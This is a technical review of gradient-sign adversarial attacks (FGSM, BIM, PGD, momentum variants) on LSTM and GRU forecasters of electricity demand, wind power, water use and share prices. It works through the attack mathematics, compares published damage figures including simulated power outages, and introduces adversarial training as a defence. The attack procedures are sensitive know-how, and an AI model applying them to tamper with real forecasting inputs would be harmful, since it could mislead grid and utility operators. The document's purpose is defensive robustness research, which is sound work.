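# Defending recurrent neural network forecasters against gradient-sign attacks: adversarial training and input sanitisation

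## How recurrent forecasters work and how gradient-sign attacks mislead them

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a numerical summary of the earlier elements. Engineers use these networks to forecast electricity demand, wind power, water use and the remaining life of machines from recent measurements. The common types are the simple recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the encoder-decoder, which joins two recurrent networks.

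An attacker can make these forecasts much worse by making small, well-chosen changes to the incoming measurements. Gradient-sign attacks choose the changes using the sign of the model's gradient, which takes the least computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the basic method to fool image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) applied it to LSTM and GRU forecasters of household electricity use and share prices. Two families of defence followed, adversarial training, which trains the forecaster on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers, and input sanitisation, which cleans the inputs before they reach the forecaster. How well either can work depends on the forecaster and the attack.

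### The forecasting task

A forecaster takes the last L values of a series, called the look-back window, and returns the next H values, where H is the horizon. To make training examples, engineers slide the window along the historical record, usually one time step at a time, and pair each window with the values that follow it. The window has no standard length. *An Experimental Review on Deep Learning Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) compares windows of 1.25, 2 and 3 times the horizon. Mode and Hoque gave their electricity models 14 hourly steps of seven variables, such as power and voltage, so each input held 98 numbers.

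Some inputs are predictions. The wind-farm model in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) takes as input the past 12 hours of measured power and a weather service's wind-speed forecast for the next 8 hours. The paper's attacks alter only the wind-speed forecast.

Engineers rescale the data before training because the functions inside a recurrent network level off for large inputs. One method maps each series onto the range from 0 to 1 using its smallest and largest recorded values. Another, standardisation, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) lists several forecasters that standardise every input window separately, which helps when the level of the series drifts between training and use.

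Three measures of error recur in this literature. For n forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ of true values $y_i$, the root mean square error (RMSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}$$

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i-y_i|$$

$$\mathrm{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_i-y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

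RMSE gives large misses extra weight. Four forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 megawatts have an MAE of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.6. MAPE can be used to compare forecast errors for a village and a city, but it becomes very large when the true value is close to zero, as the output of a wind farm is on a calm day. Clean error is any of these measures on untouched test data, and attacked error is the same measure on test data that an attacker has altered.

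In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attack a power-consumption forecaster only at selected moments and compute the attacked RMSE over those moments alone. This figure is therefore not comparable with an RMSE over a whole test set.

### Inside an LSTM

An LSTM keeps two lists of numbers as it moves through the window: a cell state $c_t$, which acts as its long-term memory, and an output $h_t$, which it passes to the next step. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard equations. Without the optional "peephole" connections, which many versions omit, they are:

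$$i_t=\sigma(W_i x_t+R_i h_{t-1}+b_i)$$

$$f_t=\sigma(W_f x_t+R_f h_{t-1}+b_f)$$

$$o_t=\sigma(W_o x_t+R_o h_{t-1}+b_o)$$

$$z_t=\tanh(W_z x_t+R_z h_{t-1}+b_z)$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot z_t$$

$$h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the measurement (or list of measurements) at time t. Training adjusts the weights, which are the matrices W and R and the offsets b. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication.

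The candidate $z_t$ is the new information available at this step. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, from none at 0 to all at 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains. After ten steps, about 60% of a stored value remains if the forget gate stays at 0.95, and about 0.1% if it stays at 0.5. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$, which feeds the next step and the forecast. The earliest LSTMs had no forget gate, but Greff and colleagues found in their experiments that it was one of the two most critical components.

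After the last step of the window, ordinary layers turn the final $h_t$ into a forecast. The wind-power model in *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is typical in size, with 64 LSTM units followed by layers of 64, 32, 16 and 1 unit.

*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GRU, which drops the separate cell state. A single update gate balances old content against new, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate state. In an encoder-decoder, one recurrent network condenses the input window into a summary, and a second produces the forecast from that summary one step at a time.

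### What the attacker can do

Gradient-sign attacks take place at forecast time. The attacker alters the inputs to a trained model and leaves the training data and the weights alone. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on recurrent networks in these terms. Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem with separate defences. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by several main criteria, including the stage of a system's life at which they occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

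Min and colleagues point out that wind forecasters commonly fetch wind speed, wind direction and temperature from online weather services, so an attacker could plausibly intercept or change those numbers in transit.

A white-box attacker knows the forecaster's architecture and weights and can use them to compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have this knowledge, and often trains a substitute model, creates altered inputs that mislead it, and sends those inputs to the target. This works to the extent that inputs which mislead one network also mislead another, a property called transfer. Black-box tests vary in how much the attacker knows about the target. In the test by Min and colleagues, the attacker lacks the target's weights but uses a substitute with almost the same design, a 64-unit LSTM that differs from the target by one extra 32-unit layer. They chose the same model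 type because it improves transfer.

The last element is the perturbation budget ε, the most by which the attacker may change any single input value:

$$x'_t=x_t+\delta_t,\qquad |\delta_t|\le\varepsilon$$

For inputs with several variables, the limit applies to each variable at each step. Since ε is in scaled units, its physical size depends on the scaling. On data scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.15 is 15% of the recorded range. Heinrich and colleagues also use 0.15, but on standardised wind speeds, where it is about 0.5 metres per second. They chose it so that, on the power curve of a common turbine, a wind speed change of that size could never move the true output by more than 10% of rated power.

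The budget ε is an imperfect measure of how hard an attack is to detect. Anand and Pappas (2026) study a different type of forecaster in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. They argue that detection limits real attackers and that a fixed cap on the size of the change is arbitrary. Their objection is reasonable, because a small change can look odder than a large one. Other researchers keep ε but add a second limit. Min and colleagues cap the share of input values that the attacker may change, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues cap the share of time steps. Most published tests of recurrent forecasters still use ε alone, which keeps the formulas simple.

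### From the gradient to the attack

Training a forecaster means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}$, usually the squared or absolute error, while the data stay fixed. The attacker does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the data change, so as to raise the loss. Write $g_t$ for the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_t$, the rate at which the loss rises as the value at step t rises. For small changes,

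$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+\sum_t g_t\,\delta_t$$

Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_t$ has the same sign as $g_t$ and uses the whole budget. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the forecast and y the true value. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the $|g_t|$. So the damage grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this adding-up as the main cause of the weakness, and they named LSTMs among the networks whose designers had deliberately made them behave almost linearly, because near-linear models are easier to train.

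The attack needs $g_t$ for every step of the window, and a recurrent network seems to pose a difficulty here, since its output feeds back into itself. Papernot and colleagues removed it by unfolding: write the network out as a chain with one copy per time step, and the loop disappears. A change in $x_t$ then affects $h_t$, which affects $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to the final state $h_T$. The chain rule multiplies the links:

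$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

(In an LSTM the state that passes along the chain is $h_t$ and $c_t$ together.) One backward sweep from the last step to the first yields all these products, because each step reuses the result from the step after it. This is backpropagation through time, the procedure that trained the network in the first place. Greff and colleagues give the final stage for an LSTM, where the gradient for the input collects one contribution from the candidate and one from each gate:

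$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t}=W_z^{\top}\delta z_t+W_i^{\top}\delta i_t+W_f^{\top}\delta f_t+W_o^{\top}\delta o_t$$

Each δ on the right is the gradient of the loss with respect to that component just before its activation function is applied. Ordinary training needs this last line only if there is another trainable layer below the LSTM. An attacker does the whole calculation to obtain this line, and the calculation takes about as much computing time as one training step.

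Along the direct route through an LSTM's cell state, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by the forget gate's value, $f_t$. Values near 1 let the LSTM use a reading from many hours ago, but they also let an attacker change the forecast by altering that reading. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so it changes a reading that barely affects the forecast by the same ε as the most influential one.

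A single step relies on the gradient at the original input, which may mislead once the input has moved. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(0)}=x,\qquad x^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(k)}}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big\}$$

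Clipping moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues also clip to the range of valid pixel values; the equivalent for a forecaster would be to rule out negative wind speeds. FGSM is the special case with one step and α = ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually begins from a random point within the budget:

$$x^{(0)}=x+u,\qquad u_t\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

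Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. On image classifiers, they restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This may not hold for every LSTM.

Researchers use these names loosely. Heinrich and colleagues call their attack PGD, but by the definitions above it is BIM, because it starts from the unaltered input. They did not use random starts because these made no significant difference in their preliminary tests. They take 100 steps of size 2ε/100, enough to cross the permitted range from one edge to the other. Min and colleagues build their attack on another variant, the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), which takes the sign of a running accumulation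 of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone.

All these formulas contain y, the true future value, which is unknown at forecast time. Researchers who test on historical data can look y up, which gives their simulated attacker an advantage over a real one, who has to guess it. If the attacker uses the model's own clean forecast as the guess, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM can take a first step. PGD's random start avoids this problem. Another solution is to guess only whether the forecast should go up or down. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe an earlier method that trains a separate classifier to make that choice.

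### What the attacker wants

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label. A forecast is a number that can be wrong by any amount and in either direction, so Heinrich and colleagues proposed three categories of goal for attacks on forecasters.

An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible, in whichever direction:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

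The attacker has no control over the result, which may be so absurd that an operator notices.

A semi-targeted attack also maximises the error, but it constrains the forecast. For example, the attacker might want the predicted wind power to be as wrong as possible while staying between 50% and 70% of capacity. Heinrich and colleagues implement this by subtracting a penalty, with a weight of 1,000, from the loss whenever the forecast leaves the permitted range. An attack that pushes the forecast as far as possible up or down is also semi-targeted. Min and colleagues do this by maximising the forecast multiplied by +1 to push it up, or by −1 to push it down.

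A targeted attack steers the forecast towards a particular pattern $y_{adv}$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y_{adv})$$

In the BIM or PGD formula, this means replacing y with $y_{adv}$ and changing the plus sign before α to a minus. Heinrich and colleagues tried rising, falling, constant and zigzag patterns. A market manipulator might want any of the first three, while the zigzag tests how freely an attacker can shape the forecast.

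### A one-unit example

The smallest possible recurrent forecaster shows the mechanism in full. It has one unit and no squeezing functions:

$$h_t=0.8\,h_{t-1}+0.2\,x_t,\qquad h_0=0$$

The forecast is $h_{10}$, the state after ten inputs. This is a GRU with its update gate stuck at 0.8 and the raw input as its candidate. Written out, the forecast is a weighted sum in which the latest value has weight 0.2, the one before it 0.16, then 0.128, and so on back to about 0.027 for the oldest:

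$$h_{10}=\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.2\times0.8^{\,10-t}\,x_t$$

With squared error as the loss, the gradient for each input is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_t}=2\,(h_{10}-y)\times0.2\times0.8^{\,10-t}$$

The weights are all positive, so the sign depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the truth. If it is above, FGSM adds ε to every one of the ten inputs. With ε = 0.1 the forecast shifts by

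$$0.1\times(1-0.8^{10})\approx0.089$$

Because the model is linear, no other change within the budget does more damage, and BIM and PGD with enough steps end at the same point.

Random noise within the same bounds does far less. If each input receives an independent change drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, positive and negative changes largely cancel. The standard deviation of the resulting shift is

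$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3}}\times\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{9}(0.2\times0.8^{k})^2}\approx0.019$$

The attack shifts the forecast by nearly five of these standard deviations. Heinrich and colleagues strengthen their noise baseline by drawing noise 100 times and keeping the worst draw. Here that would typically shift the forecast by a little under 0.05, about half the shift from the one-step gradient attack.

Suppose every input is 0.5 and the true next value is 0.43. The clean forecast is about 0.446, an error of 0.016. After the attack it is about 0.536, an error of 0.106. A targeted attacker who wants a forecast of 0.50 needs to add only about 0.06 to each input, but cannot reach 0.60 at this budget. An attacker who could change only the last three inputs would still produce more than half of the full attack's shift.

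The worst perturbation here has the same sign at every step, so the plotted series looks as if it came from a meter that reads 0.1 too high, without the jaggedness people tend to associate with an attack. Some forecasters standardise each window separately and then add the window's mean back to the forecast. In that case standardising does not remove the offset, and the forecast moves by the full 0.1.

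The example also reproduces a problem that Su and colleagues found in most published attacks. The same reading appears in many overlapping windows, and the usual method attacks each window separately. If the forecast is too high for one window and too low for the next, FGSM adds 0.1 to a reading in the first window and subtracts 0.1 from the same reading in the second. An attacker who tampers with a stored record cannot make both changes. Altering each window as the forecaster fetches it would make this possible, but that requires more access than most papers explicitly describe.

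If a forecaster's weights are positive and sum to less than one, as they do here, its forecast can never shift by more than ε. Other forecasters amplify the change. For example, a model that extends the latest trend forecasts $2x_{10}-x_9$. Its weights have opposite signs, so the worst perturbation raises the last value by 0.1 and lowers the one before it by 0.1, which moves the forecast by 0.3, three times the budget. A trained LSTM can behave in both ways, and the mix may change with the input, so the damage a given budget does to a real forecaster has to be measured.

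## How much damage the attacks do to undefended forecasters

Published measurements range from almost no change in forecast error to a nearly eightfold rise. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up the attack and report its effect, so readers need to account for those differences before using the figures to judge a defence.

### Electricity use and share prices

Mode and Hoque tested an LSTM, a GRU and a convolutional network (CNN), which is not recurrent and slides learned filters along the input window. They trained each type of network on two tasks. The first was to predict a household's hourly power use, with three years of data for training and a fourth for testing. The second was to predict Google's opening share price from the previous 60 days. They attacked each network with FGSM at ε = 0.2, and with BIM at the same ε in 200 steps of 0.001. To test whether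 the attacks transfer between networks, they also gave each network the inputs they had computed against the other two.

The table gives the percentage rise in RMSE, first under FGSM and then under BIM. Each row corresponds to the network that supplied the gradients, and each column to the network under attack.

| Gradients from | Power: CNN | Power: LSTM | Power: GRU | Shares: CNN | Shares: LSTM | Shares: GRU |
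|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9 / 25.9 | 10.2 / 18.7 | 10.8 / 18.1 | 16.0 / 35.2 | 16.9 / 24.1 | 16.2 / 23.4 |
| LSTM | 8.3 / 16.9 | 12.3 / 22.9 | 7.5 / 11.2 | 13.1 / 18.6 | 12.9 / 27.2 | 11.1 / 16.4 |
| GRU | 9.2 / 16.5 | 6.6 / 11.7 | 11.0 / 21.7 | 13.8 / 19.7 | 11.6 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 28.9 |

In the white-box attacks, BIM raised the recurrent networks' errors by 22% to 29%, about twice as much as FGSM. Errors in individual forecasts were sometimes much larger. In one test hour, BIM cut the CNN's forecast from 2.10 kW to 0.37 kW.

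The attacks were weaker when transferred to another model, but they still did damage. BIM inputs computed on one recurrent network kept between half and three-fifths of their effect when used against the other, while those computed on the CNN kept at least four-fifths against both recurrent networks. This is a little surprising, because Min and colleagues chose a substitute of the same type as the target to improve transfer.

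On share prices, FGSM inputs computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, but those computed on the LSTM itself raised it by only 12.9%, so the white-box attack did not find the most damaging input. Mode and Hoque also found that larger perturbation budgets added little to the damage from FGSM but kept increasing the damage from BIM. A single-step attack at ε = 0.2 therefore understates how vulnerable these networks are.

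### Daily water demand

Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, attacked an LSTM that forecasts water consumption for a Spanish supply network. It forms part of a digital twin, a computer replica of the network that live measurements keep up to date. The inputs are daily records of consumption and temperature, and the attack changes both at every step. The budgets are far smaller than Mode and Hoque's, at most 0.01 on min-max scaled data. The FGSM results were:

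| ε | MAE | RMSE | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.33 | 20.65 | 24.42 |
| 0.001 | 12.66 | 20.86 | 25.26 |
| 0.005 | 13.96 | 21.72 | 28.61 |
| 0.008 | 14.93 | 22.39 | 31.10 |
| 0.01 | 15.57 | 22.84 | 32.75 |

The MAE rises almost linearly, by about 0.32 for every 0.001 of budget. Over so small a range the LSTM behaves like the linear one-unit example, so PGD's extra steps added almost nothing, although Homaei and colleagues call PGD the more severe attack. At ε = 0.01 it produced a MAPE of 32.79%. Their PGD formula starts from the unaltered input, so it is BIM by the definitions used here. A second model, which they call "LSTM+" without explanation, fared slightly worse, with MAPE rising from 25.0% to 35.6% under FGSM.

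The choice of error measure changes how bad the attack looks. At ε = 0.01, FGSM raised RMSE by 11%, MAE by 26% and MAPE by 34%. Suppose the attack simply added 3.23 units, the rise in MAE, to every miss. The new RMSE would then be

$$\sqrt{20.65^2+2\times3.23\times12.33+3.23^2}\approx22.7$$

which is very close to the measured 22.8. The clean RMSE owes much to a few large misses, and three more units on each of those make little difference. MAPE gives extra weight to days of low demand, when the same shift is a larger share of the true value.

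Homaei and colleagues also tried to make the attack harder to notice by varying ε. Their program picks from five budgets between 0.0001 and 0.005, and becomes more likely to repeat a choice that brings MAPE to between 30% and 50%. In their own FGSM results, MAPE reaches 30% only with the largest budget, and only on the second model. As evidence that the attack is stealthy, they offer plots of the altered series but no test against a detector.

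### Why the figures differ so much

The most dramatic results come from an earlier paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019), which forecast Switzerland's hourly electricity load with an LSTM, a simple recurrent network and a feed-forward network. It tested two black-box attacks, both of which take repeated gradient-sign steps. The first computes gradients on a substitute model trained on the target's training data. The second estimates the target's gradients by querying it, raising and then lowering one input and measuring how far the forecast moves.

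The substitute attack raised the Swiss LSTM's MAPE from 1.51% to 9.04%, and the query attack raised it to 11.87%. The same attacks raised the simple recurrent network's MAPE from 1.58% to 9.82% and 11.68%, respectively. These errors are six to eight times the clean ones, whereas the water LSTM's MAPE grew by only a third. The increases in percentage points are similar, at 7.5 and 10.4 for the Swiss LSTM and 8.3 for the water LSTM. The ratios differ because the Swiss forecaster was much more accurate before the attacks.

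The budgets are also hard to compare. Chen and colleagues let the attacker change temperature forecasts by up to 4°F, about 2.2°C. If the recorded temperatures spanned 80°F, that would be an ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mode and Hoque quote normalised share prices such as 0.781 but do not say how they scaled their data. If they used a scale from 0 to 1, their ε of 0.2 allowed changes of up to a fifth of the recorded range.

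Even when a paper states that it used min-max scaling, the size of ε in the original units depends on the highest and lowest values in the record. If daily water use ranges from 50 to 250 units, ε = 0.01 equals 2 units. A single faulty reading of 1,050 would widen the range to 1,000 units, and the same ε would equal 10 units.

Step size can matter as much as the choice of attack. Su and colleagues attacked TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road-traffic data. BIM raised its mean squared error (MSE, the square of RMSE) by 86%, but PGD, which most researchers regard as the stronger attack, raised it by only 60% with the same budget. This is probably because both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, just enough for BIM to reach the edge of the permitted range. If PGD's random start lies at −0.5ε when the best change is +ε, ten steps bring it only to +0.5ε. If the gradient's sign never changes,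 PGD's final position averages +0.75ε. Heinrich and colleagues avoided this problem by taking steps that add up to 2ε.

*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) has a similar oddity. Its temperature forecasters, which include LSTM, GRU and simple recurrent networks, had an RMSE of 0.09 under FGSM and BIM but 0.07 under PGD. The experimenters tuned the settings separately for each attack and model, so the ordering is weak evidence of the attacks' relative strength.

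The last difference is which inputs the attacker can change. Mode and Hoque changed at least six of their seven power variables. Chen and colleagues changed only temperatures, not past load or the calendar inputs, and the forecasts still went badly wrong. Heinrich and colleagues also changed only one kind of input, wind-speed forecasts, but this raised their wind-farm LSTM's RMSE only from 12.90% to 15.30% of capacity. The damage probably depends more on how strongly the forecast relies on the inputs the attacker can change than on how many there are.

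Chen and colleagues also simulated how the bad forecasts would affect a power system with seven generators. When the attacker pushed the load forecasts down, operators scheduled too little generation. Over ten weeks, the system had to cut off some customers on 27% of days under the substitute attack and on 31% under the query attack. Average error measures don't capture the difference between these outages and the effects of equally large over-forecasts, which mostly cost money because operators start generators they don't need.

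### One reading in many windows

All these attacks can change the same reading differently in every window that contains it, which a real attacker may not be able to do. With a look-back window of 96 hours, each hourly reading appears in 96 windows. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023), which studies classifiers, distinguishes an attacker who changes each value once from one who can change it differently in every window. The second attacker can do anything the first can, so its best attack is always at least as damaging.

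How much an attacker loses by changing each reading only once depends on the forecaster. Suppose the attacker wants every forecast to be too high and has a budget of 0.1. The one-unit forecaster described earlier has only positive weights, so every window calls for the same change, +0.1, and there is no conflict. The forecaster that extends the latest trend, $2x_{10}-x_9$, is different. Each window calls for a higher last reading and a lower one before it, but the last reading in one window is the second-last in the next. Separate attacks shift every forecast by 0.3. If reading t gets a single change $p_t$, the forecast that follows it shifts by

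$$2p_t-p_{t-1}$$

Over a long run this averages out to the mean of the $p_t$, which cannot exceed 0.1. The attacker loses two-thirds of the damage.

Su and colleagues call changes that obey this rule temporally unified perturbations, and they devised a method for finding them. For each reading $v_t$, it adds up the loss gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

$$g_t=\sum_{i\,:\,v_t\in x_i}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_i}{\partial v_t}$$

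Here $x_i$ is the i-th window and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its loss. The method then changes the reading in ten steps, according to the sign of a running accumulation of these sums. The total change cannot exceed 10% of the reading's value, so a reading near zero can hardly change.

On the traffic data, the rule removed most of the damage to TimesNet. FGSM raised MSE by 86% when it could treat every window separately, but by only 3.8% when Su and colleagues made it obey the rule by picking one of the conflicting changes to each reading at random. Random picking is a crude way to obey the rule because it mixes changes that FGSM designed for different windows. Su and colleagues' own method raised MSE by 15.5% under the same rule. The rule therefore limits attacks less than the drop from 86% to 3.8% suggests, and an even better method might do more damage.

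SegRNN is the only recurrent forecaster among the four in these tests. Under the rule, the new method raised its MSE by 10.6% on electricity transformer data, 14.8% on electricity consumption and 4.0% on traffic, which are rises of only about 5%, 7% and 2% in RMSE. FGSM with random picking raised MSE by 6.6%, 8.3% and 0.3%. Su and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on SegRNN without the rule, so how much the rule weakens attacks on a recurrent forecaster remains unmeasured. The attacks by Mode and Hoque and by Homaei and colleagues treat windows separately, so their figures may well overstate what an attacker could do by changing each reading once.

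The summed gradient also depends on far more future values than a live attacker could easily guess. Su and colleagues used 96-step windows to forecast the next 96 steps, so the method chooses the change to one reading using true values up to 191 steps later, about eight days for hourly data.

### Attacks on live data

A live attacker who can change each reading only once can alter only the newest one, because the earlier ones are already in the record. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a classifier, calls an attacked window extendable if the attacker can change the next reading, within the permitted limits, so that the next window also misleads the model. An attack that does the most damage now may leave the attacker no effective change at the next step.

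For some forecasters this hardly matters. In the one-unit example, changing the newest reading by 0.1 moves the forecast by only 0.02. But if the attacker keeps adding 0.1 to each new reading, the earlier changes stay in the window, and the shift reaches the full 0.089 after ten readings.

INTARG, a method by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, attacks a live forecaster that keeps only a fixed-size buffer of recent data. The forecaster is a CNN, not a recurrent network. INTARG attacks at fewer than 10% of time steps, choosing those where the forecaster's prediction interval is wide compared with recent ones. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The benchmark is a non-selective attack from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), a paper that used FGSM and BIM against LSTM forecasters.

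Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report errors up to 2.42 times those of the non-selective attack, not 2.42 times the clean error. They describe the chosen moments, when intervals are wide, as ones of high confidence. But a wide interval normally signals low confidence, and they note that intervals widen in volatile periods. The forecaster may well have been making large errors at those moments even without the attack.

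Their results on household power data suggest the same thing. With BIM, tripling ε from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the selective attack's RMSE only from 0.280 to 0.310, while the non-selective attack's RMSE rose from 0.129 to 0.287. Because the selective attack's RMSE barely changes with ε, the attack probably causes little of that error. They don't report the clean RMSE for the same moments, which would settle the matter. They also don't compare the attack with and without access to the full history, so we can't tell from the experiment how much protection a short buffer provides.

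### What a defence study must specify

A defence can look good simply because the attack was weak. In the water-demand test at ε = 0.001, even a perfect defence would recover less than one percentage point of MAPE. A study therefore has to report the budget in physical units, the scaling, the starting point, and the number and size of steps. *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025) does part of this for an LSTM under PGD, reporting budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, a random start, steps of a quarter of the budget, and attacks on 10% or 20% of the data. But it averages the results over all these scenarios, which hides the effect of each setting. The share of data under attack also matters, because an attack that doubles the MAE on a tenth of otherwise typical windows raises the overall MAE by only 10%.

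One could adequately describe the attack on the Swiss load forecaster as follows. The attacker knows the model's weights and can change only the temperature forecasts, each by at most 4°F. Each temperature gets a single change, which applies in every window that contains it. The attack pushes the load forecast down, so it doesn't need the true load. It starts from the original values and takes 40 steps of 0.2°F, which add up to twice the 4°F limit. The study reports clean and attacked MAPE for the same hours, alongside the error under random temperature changes of the same maximum size.

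## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, engineers attack the forecaster while it is learning and train it to give the correct forecast anyway. Researchers use the name for several procedures, which differ in how much computation they need and which attacks they protect against.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the recorded data. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average:

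$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over windows x and the true values y that follow them. The inner maximum is the loss after the most harmful change the budget allows, so if it is small for some window, no permitted attack can do much damage there. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to keep this worst-case loss low on average.

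For a linear forecaster the maximum has an exact formula. Let the weights on the inputs be $w_t$ and let e be the clean error. With squared error as the loss,

$$\max_{|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon}\Big(e+\sum_t w_t\delta_t\Big)^2=\Big(|e|+\varepsilon\sum_t|w_t|\Big)^2$$

The objective therefore penalises both clean error and large weights. The weights of the one-unit forecaster described earlier add up to 0.89, while the absolute values of the weights in the forecaster that extends the latest trend, $2x_{10}-x_9$, add up to 3. Adversarial training favours forecasters that react less to each reading, which can reduce accuracy on clean data.

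An LSTM has no such formula, so engineers approximate the maximum with FGSM or PGD. The worst-case loss may be higher than the loss these attacks find, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

To adjust the weights, Mądry and colleagues compute the attacked input, hold it fixed, and lower the loss at that point as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Their experiments on image networks met neither condition, because some of the networks' internal functions have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. An LSTM with the usual σ and tanh functions is smooth, so training it with PGD fails only the second condition.

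### The training loop

For a recurrent forecaster, one version of the procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of look-back windows, with the true values that follow them.
2. Keeping the weights fixed, attack each window with FGSM, BIM or PGD.
3. Run the forecaster on the attacked windows and compare its forecasts with the true values.
4. Backpropagate this loss to the weights and update them.
5. Discard the perturbations and return to step 1.

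The targets stay correct because the attacker changes the record and not the world: a falsified meter reading today does not alter tomorrow's demand.

Step 2 should change only the inputs an attacker could reach. Heinrich and colleagues perturb only the wind-speed forecasts, so their training offers no direct protection against false power measurements. The loop also attacks each window separately, which prepares the forecaster for a stronger attacker than one who can change each reading only once, and this extra protection may be unnecessary.

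Engineers usually stop training when the error on a held-out validation set stops falling. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits, its error on clean validation data levelled off while its error on attacked validation data was still changing, so they used the error on attacked data to decide when to stop. Engineers who use clean error to decide when to stop training a forecaster may stop too early.

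### Different procedures with one name

Some studies compute the attacked examples once and add them to the training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* describes its main defence as attacking the data at several values of ε, adding the attacked copies to the originals, and training on the enlarged set. The loop above instead computes fresh examples for every batch, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014 so that the examples would stay effective as the model changed.

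The difference matters because a fixed set contains attacks on the old weights. Suppose the original forecaster is $2x_{10}-x_9$ and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the last two readings by 0.1 in opposite directions, which moves the forecast by 0.3. A forecaster trained on a fixed set of these examples could learn the rule

$$\hat{y}=x_{10}+x_9-x_8$$

The forecaster is still as vulnerable as before, although the defence appears complete because this rule extends a straight line perfectly and the old perturbations now cancel out. A new attack that raises $x_{10}$ and $x_9$ and lowers $x_8$ again moves the forecast by 0.3. Fresh examples would have exposed this at the next update.

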